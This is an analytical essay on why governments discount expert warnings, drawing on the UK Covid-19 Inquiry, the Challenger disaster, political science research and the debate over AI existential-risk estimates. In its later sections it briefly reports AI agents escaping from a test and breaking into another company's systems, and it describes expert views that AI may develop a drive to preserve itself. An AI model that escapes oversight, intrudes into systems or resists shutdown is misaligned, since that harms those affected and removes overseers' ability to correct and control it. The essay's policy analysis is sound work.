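Someone in government has to understand a technical warning before they can explain it to a minister. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, describes the obstacles to employing people who can do this. He mentions public sector pay and rigid promotion structures, which frustrate staff. Even well-meant practices, such as hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, can make it harder to spot someone with a rare specialism.

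Security clearance is a more direct obstacle. The checks are justified because AI secrets are valuable to other states, but the process is long and restrictive, and it can stop experts without many years of residence in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. The person who best understands a test result might therefore be unable to attend the meeting about it, leaving a less knowledgeable colleague to answer questions.

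Wallich also reports some progress. AISI has piloted a faster way to approve new staff, and more than 400 civil servants have taken a course on advanced AI that he helped to develop. He gives no example of an assessment that was wrong because the right person was missing. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) makes a broader complaint about the United States and calls on the government to rebuild its expertise.

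A shortage of staff can also limit which dangers officials consider. Katharine Hammond ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced Britain's national risk assessments in the years before Covid-19. She told the Inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked Britain second in the world overall and first for rapid response. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said officials had assured him that Britain was one of the best-placed countries to respond to a pandemic. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain was ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

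One severe warning did reach Hancock. When he took the job in July 2018, his first briefing described pandemic flu as the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance in any year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. The system could therefore get a warning about an unlikely catastrophe to a minister. Its mistake was to treat flu as representative of every pandemic, so nobody prepared separately for an outbreak of another disease on the same scale. Public Health England, the agency responsible for dealing with outbreaks, had only ever planned for a few hundred cases of such a disease.

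It was reasonable to put flu first, as experts across the Western world did, and Hallett agrees that it is still the greatest pandemic risk. But the coronaviruses SARS and MERS had initially killed about 10% and 35% of the people known to have caught them. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on infectious diseases, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. He and fellow witness Charlotte Hammer also thought that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to have been fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and Hallett agreed.

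Hallett identified five flaws in how officials assessed the risk:

- They relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic flu.
- They planned to cope with mass illness and death but gave little thought to stopping the disease from spreading.
- They neglected knock-on effects, including those of the government's own response. The assessments did not fully analyse the risks of a lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.
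- They overlooked long-term problems, such as poverty and poor health, that made some people more vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as test people and trace their contacts on a large scale.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the method, including its flaws. Scotland produced its own document mostly by replacing the British population figures with Scottish ones. A second assessment of this kind looks like independent confirmation but repeats the first judgement.

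The assessments also contained unsupported reassurance. From 2008 to 2019, they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only individual health agencies' interim plans, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Some advisers had noticed that the method was weak. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told David Cameron, the prime minister, that officials made only patchy use of the risk assessment to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond in July 2019 that the assessment did not properly capture how one risk could worsen another. She agreed that this was worth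 exploring, but the pandemic began within months. Officials can easily agree with criticism of a method and then put off acting on it, because it comes with no deadline.

Most of the scientific committees answered only the questions that officials put to them. Sir Peter Horby, who chaired the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said the health department set the content of the group's meetings and did not encourage members to look further. Wendy Barclay, a virologist in the group, said its agendas were too full for members to consider the unexpected. Sir Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew, the department had never asked the committee about pandemics other than flu.

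These remits left gaps between the committees. Horby's group did not advise on hypothetical new viruses. Another group considered only diseases that spread from animals, and the committee on dangerous pathogens was not responsible for looking out for new threats. Barclay admitted that she had assumed other groups were discussing the rest.

Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the respiratory virus group before Horby, did not consider narrow questions a fault and said that a government advisory committee should keep to its brief. Whitty preferred committees to spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on questions it had not asked. Hallett agreed with Whitty because the people who commission advice may not know what they need to ask. She also found that the advice was too heavily biomedical, so ministers heard little about the economic and social effects of their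 options.

Many witnesses, including Cameron, blamed *groupthink*, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two others, Dame Jenny Harries and Claas Kirchhelle, rejected this explanation. Hallett thought groupthink was partly to blame, but observed that the word describes an outcome without explaining how it came about. The narrow questions seem to explain more. In the evidence she quotes, Barclay and Horby describe agendas that other people had already filled, rather than colleagues talking them out of a worry about coronaviruses.

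Ministers were poorly placed to spot the problem. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had been responsible for resilience, said it would have been absurd for him to overrule the scientists, but that he should have wondered whether they had "asked the right questions".

A narrow circle can also cause trouble by leaving out the experts. CAISI's testers had examined the two Anthropic models targeted by the American order, but they apparently had little say in it. The British pandemic committees had better access to officials, but nobody had asked them the most important question.

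### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. On that cold morning, one of the joints failed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what had happened the night before.

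Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the seals had been at about 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them. The engineers raised their concerns in an early evening call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, but his fellow manager Stanley Reinartz thought the company was only raising questions. Reinartz did not pass the concerns up to the manager of the shuttle programme.

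In a second call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. The evidence was suggestive but thin. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, but he could not quantify the danger. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that much more soot had got past on the cold flight.

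George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior Thiokol executive, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

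Before a normal launch, the contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he recognised the change only days later. With so little data from cold flights, neither side could prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that an engineer who claimed to have proved that every seal would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Boisjoly argued that the cold took the seals outside the conditions in which anyone had tested them, which was a good reason to delay the launch but could not prove that it would end in disaster.

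The same choice arises with AI. AISI reported to Burnham that reliable evidence for current safety techniques is lacking. This is a strong reason to wait if developers must show that they can control a system before releasing it, but a weak one if the government must first show that the system is dangerous.

The four officials Rogers asked, including the launch director and the head of NASA's shuttle flights, had not known before the launch that Thiokol objected. They also had not known the history of the O-ring problem. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, formally restricted launches because of damage to these seals, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the problem, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of it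 in the readiness reviews for *Challenger*'s last flight.

The Rogers Commission concluded that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and found that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that as the joint problems got worse, NASA had minimised them in management briefings and reports.

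Sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the original documents that NASA had followed its own procedures in launching Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had at first seen the launch as misconduct by managers who knowingly took a reckless gamble. After each earlier flight, engineers examined the damage, made repairs and saw the shuttle return safely the next time, and they gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

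Vaughan's argument challenges a common theory of why organisations break rules, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who weigh likely gains against penalties. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Large organisations also divide their work so finely that each person can act properly while the combined result breaks a rule. If she is right, harsher punishment would have done little to prevent the launch, because the managers did not think they were doing anything wrong.

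The two accounts overlap more than they conflict. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had not classed O-ring damage as an anomaly. As a result, he never learned of it through the anomaly reporting system. This was a failure of communication, as the commission said, and it happened because people had come to see the damage as normal, which was Vaughan's explanation.

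The commission and Vaughan differ more on what might have prevented the disaster. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. His testimony supports the commission, but he gave it after seven people had died, when few people would have said otherwise. Vaughan's account suggests that senior officials might have accepted the same reassurances as the managers below them. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven after foam damaged the wing. Columbia Magazine reports that the investigation echoed the findings on *Challenger*, which suggests that NASA's reforms after 1986 had not changed how its staff judged familiar damage.

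## Why do decision-makers hear a warning and not act?

The officials who launched *Challenger* did not know that engineers had objected. In other cases, decision-makers have understood a warning and still done nothing, or much less than it seemed to require.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in most major intelligence failures, decision-makers received a warning and did not act on it. He was writing about surprise attacks and badly judged wars. In a passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that the people who collect information seldom make the crucial mistakes, professional analysts occasionally do, and the decision-makers who read their work make them most often. Leaders interpret new information in light of the policies they have already chosen, and they are too busy to reconsider. Betts therefore doubted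 that reorganising the agencies would prevent such failures.

In October 1964, George Ball, a senior official at the US State Department, wrote a memorandum arguing against a larger war in Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson considered Ball's arguments but sent combat troops the following year.

The correct warning is much easier to identify after the event. Betts retells a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he supposedly said. A leader who dismisses every warning of a rare disaster will nearly always be right, and so will have little reason to change before the disaster comes.

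### What makes a warning persuasive?

Christoph Meyer, a professor of international politics at King's College London, puts more of the responsibility on the people who give warnings. With Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, he studied the warnings that came before the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) reports that earlier writers overestimated how many real warnings governments received and underestimated how hard it is to persuade anyone.

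Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, point out that a warning can contain claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do about it. A minister may accept some of these claims and reject others. She might believe that an AI system could escape its developers' control, but doubt that this is her department's problem and dislike the law the adviser proposes. Meyer and his co-authors therefore do not judge a warning only by whether it led to effective prevention.

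In their model, a warning's success depends on the source, the message, the recipient and the timing. The most effective warners tend to know the decision-maker already, have a good record, understand what the decision-maker cares about, share the same broad political outlook and accept some risk to their careers. One of the most successful warnings in the study described the humanitarian suffering and explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the government's chances of re-election.

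Many experts do not try to persuade decision-makers. Meyer names the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as one of many advisers satisfied to be "heard and understood". By contrast, Mukesh Kapila, then a senior United Nations official in Sudan, risked his career in 2004 by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio. If most advisers behave more like Woolhouse, a minister may do nothing partly because nobody has pressed her to act.

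The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 had most of the advantages in Meyer's model. It came from the government's own specialists, Burnham had already promised to make AI a priority, and it arrived the day before he faced a committee of MPs. The passages that became public contained strong claims about what might happen but no request for a law. Burnham responded with a public warning and a cabinet committee. That fits the model, although four such flexible factors could explain almost any outcome in hindsight.

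### Do voters reward prevention?

A politician who prevents a disaster may get little credit from voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Counties that received more relief after disasters gave more votes to the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and nationally each extra vote cost the government roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no detectable effect on the vote.

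Preparedness nevertheless saved a lot of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the current cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra spending cost about $6.7 million and saved about $49 million, or a little over $7 for every dollar. Flood defences also prevent damage in later cycles. Assuming a 4% annual interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value each year, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average for the projects the government funded, and the next project on the list might save less.

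Voters rewarded direct relief payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not shared benefits such as debris removal. The result may therefore reflect a preference for cash over public goods more than a preference for relief over prevention.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. It is easy to support prevention in a survey, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

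Both findings could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Politicians also seem to misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, who found that state legislators wrongly thought the public cared more about relief than preparedness. A politician who expects no reward for prevention has the same reason to neglect it even if that expectation is wrong.

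None of these researchers studied AI. The argument might apply even more strongly to AI, because voters can see a flood wall, but a test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model leaves them nothing to see. But the argument does not explain why governments responded so much faster to AI-assisted hacking than to loss of control, since voters cannot see a prevented cyber attack either.

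### Growth and rivalry with China

Officials are open about their competing goals. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told other governments in 2026 that the biggest risk was China getting ahead. Jess Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she gives possible reasons why political interest in AI safety fell between 2023 and 2025, including a stronger sense of competition, changes of government and more urgent priorities.

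Rivalry can stop a government from acting on a warning that it fully believes. Suppose ministers think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they press ahead with AI and 9% if they pause alone, because a rival country would carry on. An adviser then convinces them that both figures should be twice as high. A pause would now cut the risk from 20% to 18%, and ministers who think falling behind would be worse than two extra percentage points of risk will still press ahead. To change their minds, the adviser would have to show that a pause would reduce the risk by more, perhaps because the rival would probably agree to pause too.

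Nathan and Hyams heard similar concerns when they interviewed people working on AI and biotechnology policy. The director of one non-governmental organisation said that if a single country tightened its rules, businesses might move elsewhere. Interviewees saw ways to get around short-term thinking and badly chosen language, but the researchers recorded no ways to overcome economic and strategic competition.

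Rivalry does not weaken every warning, however. The Trump administration stopped Anthropic from offering two of its models because it feared that foreign military intelligence might use them. Governments can act quickly on a danger when doing so fits their existing goals, even if it hurts a leading company. Whittlestone therefore recommends proposals that also serve other priorities, such as preparing for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, as long as advocates are honest about their reasons.

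### How much evidence is enough?

Some decision-makers accept that a danger is possible but want more evidence before they restrict a technology. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic harm. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which focused on transparency.

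Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible standard. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other computer scientists argued that policy should be based on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them. A rule based on a mistaken theory could hold back useful research and still miss the real danger. They also wanted policymakers to work out in advance how they would respond to different kinds of evidence.

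Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They argued that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and report what they find.

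The two groups agree that governments need to know more. They differ mainly on what should happen in the meantime. The answer depends on who has the burden of proof, as the decision to launch *Challenger* did.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025), a commentary from an American think tank, shows how quickly the evidence can change. It described policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk as speculative, and approved of this for the time being, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. By August 2026, after less time than many governments need to pass a law, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

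Better evidence has not always led to action. British ministers responded promptly when AISI measured a model's hacking ability, but the figures on AI research had not led to a binding law on developers by the end of November 2026. An official who asks for more evidence may need it, or may be using the request to avoid a decision. One way to tell is to ask what result would change the official's mind, and then see whether the official acts when that result arrives.

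### A danger with no workable response

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, offered a psychological explanation for inaction in her 1992 Extended Parallel Process Model. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains that people judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. When the threat seems high, they try to control the danger if they think they can deal with it. If the response seems hopeless, they try to control their fear instead and reject the message. In that case, a more frightening warning could make action less likely.

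Researchers broadly agree that it helps to tell people how to deal with a threat, so a frightening warning that offers no remedy may be less effective. But there is little sign that such warnings regularly do harm. Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues analysed 127 research articles covering more than 27,000 people, as described in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). They found that frightening messages usually worked, and could not identify any circumstances in which the messages backfired.

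These studies mostly concern people's choices about their own lives, often their health. Unlike a smoker who decides to quit, a minister who wants to control AI needs the cooperation of parliament, companies and other countries. There are no comparable experiments on ministers and AI.

A simpler explanation than fear is that government departments work mostly with proposals and may not know what to do with a warning that does not include one. Nathan and Hyams noticed that several interviewees quickly turned from possible threats to what they could achieve by expanding existing work. One interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for "preparedness" money, the treasury wants to know what this means and what return it will get, and the ministry has no standard definition to offer.

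The British record on AI fits this explanation fairly well. When ministers warned businesses about hacking in April 2026, they could offer practical advice. But AISI's directors knew of no reliable method to offer Burnham for dealing with loss of control. Many of the American national security practitioners surveyed that year also complained that their government had no process for deciding how to respond to warning signs.

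Meyer thinks the best warnings include several options. His example is Imperial College London's Covid-19 model, which showed ministers how deaths might change under each policy they were considering. But an adviser who recommends something politically unthinkable can lose credibility. British officials at first barely considered lockdowns like those in China and Italy because they thought such measures were inconceivable, but they later imposed one. An adviser who leaves out every option that seems impossible today may leave out the one the government later needs.

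### Distrust of the messenger

Officials hear many warnings, and most come with a request for money. Meyer writes that they learn to look for the interest behind a claim. He cites a New York Times investigation that suggested American officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they thought the people giving them were biased against China.

AI companies are an obvious target for this suspicion. A company that warns about the power of its own model is also advertising it, and strict rules might burden smaller competitors more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Campaign groups have interests too, since their donors often share their fears. Some institutions that publish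 sceptical views also have interests. Brookings discloses that Meta, which develops AI models, is a donor, and states that donors do not influence its findings.

Sacks's accusation shows that at least one senior adviser distrusted, fairly or not, a company that was giving warnings, but he might have opposed stricter rules whoever had asked for them. The Trump administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic about military uses of its models, which makes it hard to separate distrust from other disagreements. A government with its own testing institute can check some of the companies' claims itself. Burnham spoke to the heads of AI companies before his committee appearance, but he read to MPs from AISI's letter.

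### Fatigue after earlier alarms

A false alarm can damage the credibility of the person who raised it. Betts reports that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. He was right in October but could not influence his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts learned this from another scholar, so it is only a suggestive anecdote.

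A warning can also look false because it worked. If a country mobilises its army and the enemy cancels the attack, the prediction of war turns out to be wrong. Swine flu may be a milder example. Meyer notes that many people still remembered accusations that Britain had overreacted to it in 2009, and this may have been one reason officials underestimated the coronavirus in 2020.

Whittlestone does not list warning fatigue among her explanations for the loss of interest in AI safety after 2023, although hundreds of prominent people had warned about human extinction that year and no disaster followed. Governments took the subject more seriously in late 2026, after three more years of warnings, so if fatigue affected them, something else outweighed it.

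### Do visible events lead to action?

Political scientists have long studied why governments suddenly act on problems they have known about for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently: people notice problems, specialists develop policies, and the political mood changes. A *policy window* opens when the three come together. It often closes quickly, so it helps to have a proposal ready.

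Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the *focusing events* that can open such a window. These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, and the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland found that an event's effect depends on who is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers who wanted to reduce earthquake damage were well organised, and Congress paid more attention to prevention after earthquakes than after hurricanes, when it concentrated on relief.

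Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior health expert recalled that the United States had rethought threats to its homeland only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The expert feared that the world would do the same with pandemic preparedness, and Covid-19 arrived within months.

If the theory applies to AI, attention should rise soon after a visible event, and the response should address the same kind of problem. Both happened in 2026. Mythos displayed its hacking ability in April, and by early June Trump had signed an order about hacking. AI agents escaped from a test in July, and by October the British government, which already had a suitable bill before Parliament, was working on incidents involving AI agents. Whittlestone had predicted that a "stunning new capability" or a high-profile failure might revive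 political interest, and had advised people to prepare policies for that moment.

The theory explains what happened next less well. In 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so a proposal was ready, but it did not become law after the July incident. In Kingdon's terms, the political support may still have been missing, although that is easy to say after any failure. No single event clearly prompted Burnham's November warning about AI building itself. The change of prime minister in July may also account for some of the October measures.

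### Accounts from people who brief officials

People who brief officials and legislators on AI describe many of these obstacles from experience. Most of them want governments to do more, and some raise money for this work. Independent records of their meetings are rare.

The head of a European think tank that campaigns on AI risk wrote in the summer of 2026 that most people working on AI at the main international institutions had never had a conversation about the catastrophic risks. Others had discussed the risks and dismissed them. After Mythos, ministers' advisers took hacking more seriously, but not the other risks, and the campaigner was still asked whether it was just hype. If this account is typical, some of the officials who seem to be refusing to act have not received the warning.

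The campaigner also described a joint submission that about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, made to an international consultation. The organisations named no specific risk in it because they worried that officials who disagreed with one example would reject the whole document. This may have been a sensible way to get a first meeting, but it gave officials no specific danger to act on.

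An executive at an American AI company has described sympathetically how a briefing on AI risk looks to an official. In this account, the official has already spent the morning thinking about a land war in Europe, possible price rises, relations with China and groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young researcher explains that a godlike technology will arrive within two years and might kill everyone. Even if the official prevents this, most people will never know there was a threat.

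A warning can sometimes lead to action even if the decision-maker is not convinced. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had persuaded a senior aide to a member of the US Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The interviewee said the member did not care about the issue, but the aide helped change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the subject. Convincing an aide can be enough to win research funding, but a member who has to defend a controversial law in public would need to be more convinced.

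### Which reasons have the best evidence for AI?

The table ranks the reasons by how well the evidence supports them for AI in particular.

| Reason | Evidence about AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Competing goals | Strong: Vance and Bessent stated their priorities openly | Interviews that also covered biotechnology |
| Demand for more evidence | Fairly strong: Newsom's veto, and Britain's quick response to hacking tests | Delays in regulating tobacco and fossil fuels |
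| No workable response | Moderate: practitioners' complaints, and the contrast between hacking and loss of control | Health experiments, for the role of fear |
| Distrust of the messenger | Limited: Sacks's accusation and a campaigner's account | Warnings about wars and Covid-19 |
| Little electoral reward | None direct | American disaster spending, where researchers disagree |
| Fatigue | None direct, and interest rose again in 2026 | Israel in 1973 and swine flu |

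Electoral reward and fatigue are therefore only inferences from other fields, as is Witte's idea that officials avoid a warning because it frightens them. These explanations may still matter more than their places in the table suggest, because politicians are more willing to admit some motives than others. A minister is much more likely to tell parliament that a law would harm growth or that the evidence is incomplete than to admit that it would win no votes or that she has stopped listening to warnings.

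## When is it right to discount an expert warning?

Ministers are sometimes right to discount a warning, because experts can be wrong and governments receive more warnings than they can act on. The most developed case for discounting warnings about AI is an attack on the numbers experts give.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that people can sensibly put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments using such figures to restrict what people do. A government that bans the open release of AI models has to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

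They see three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers who chose different sets of past accidents might get answers 20% apart, which is good enough for their purposes. But no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

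The second way is to work from a reliable theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, and they can calculate how big one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no equation predicts either.

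That leaves personal judgement, and the experts' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

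Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a minister who trusts the forecaster with the best record could still be misled about rare dangers, because no record could reveal a habit of exaggerating them. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two will differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

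Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

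In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible", for example, is a forecast. Hickman has an interest in the matter, which she discloses, because she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

In one of her examples, a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyber attack shut down the American power grid for a day. The same person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is already one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had only said that the risk was negligible.

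Hickman also describes how Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing articles that said Russia wouldn't invade. This is a weaker reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many earlier wars and crises.

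A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a more serious problem. The two say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, how do they know? Low estimates in general have the same problem. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that figure would describe today's technology and not the systems people are worried about.

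Narayanan and Kapoor answer complaints of this kind by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, and it resembles the one NASA's managers applied to the engineers before the *Challenger* disaster. It settles who has to make the case, but it doesn't make a low estimate of risk more accurate than a high one.

Their objection is also weaker now for some risks than for others. In 2024 they could write that there was little evidence to change anyone's mind about the risk. Since then, AI agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, and companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Officials can therefore use some past events to estimate the chance of a limited but expensive loss of control in the next five years, but they still have none for human extinction.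 A minister has good reason to put little weight on a figure for extinction by 2100, but much less reason to dismiss an estimate for the smaller event.

### Why do the experts disagree?

Experts mostly don't disagree about existential risk because they want different things. If they did, a minister could treat their warnings like the demands of rival lobby groups. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-running interview series with many AI researchers and executives. They sorted each premise into one of five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

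Existential risk was the most polarised topic, with 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for the effect of AI on jobs. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about present facts. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a friendship with a machine is worth having.

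Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects countermeasures to follow each new danger. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. They disagree, among other things, about whether people could recover from a failure. A minister can investigate this, for instance by asking AISI how quickly a company could shut down a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

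One interviewer chose the podcast's guests, and people may give different reasons in public from the ones that convinced them. But a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, in which people with opposing views spent months discussing their disagreements, also traced much of the dispute to broad views of how the world works. Few participants changed their minds. More discussion is therefore unlikely to produce the agreement that some officials are waiting for.

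Ignorance may also explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on.

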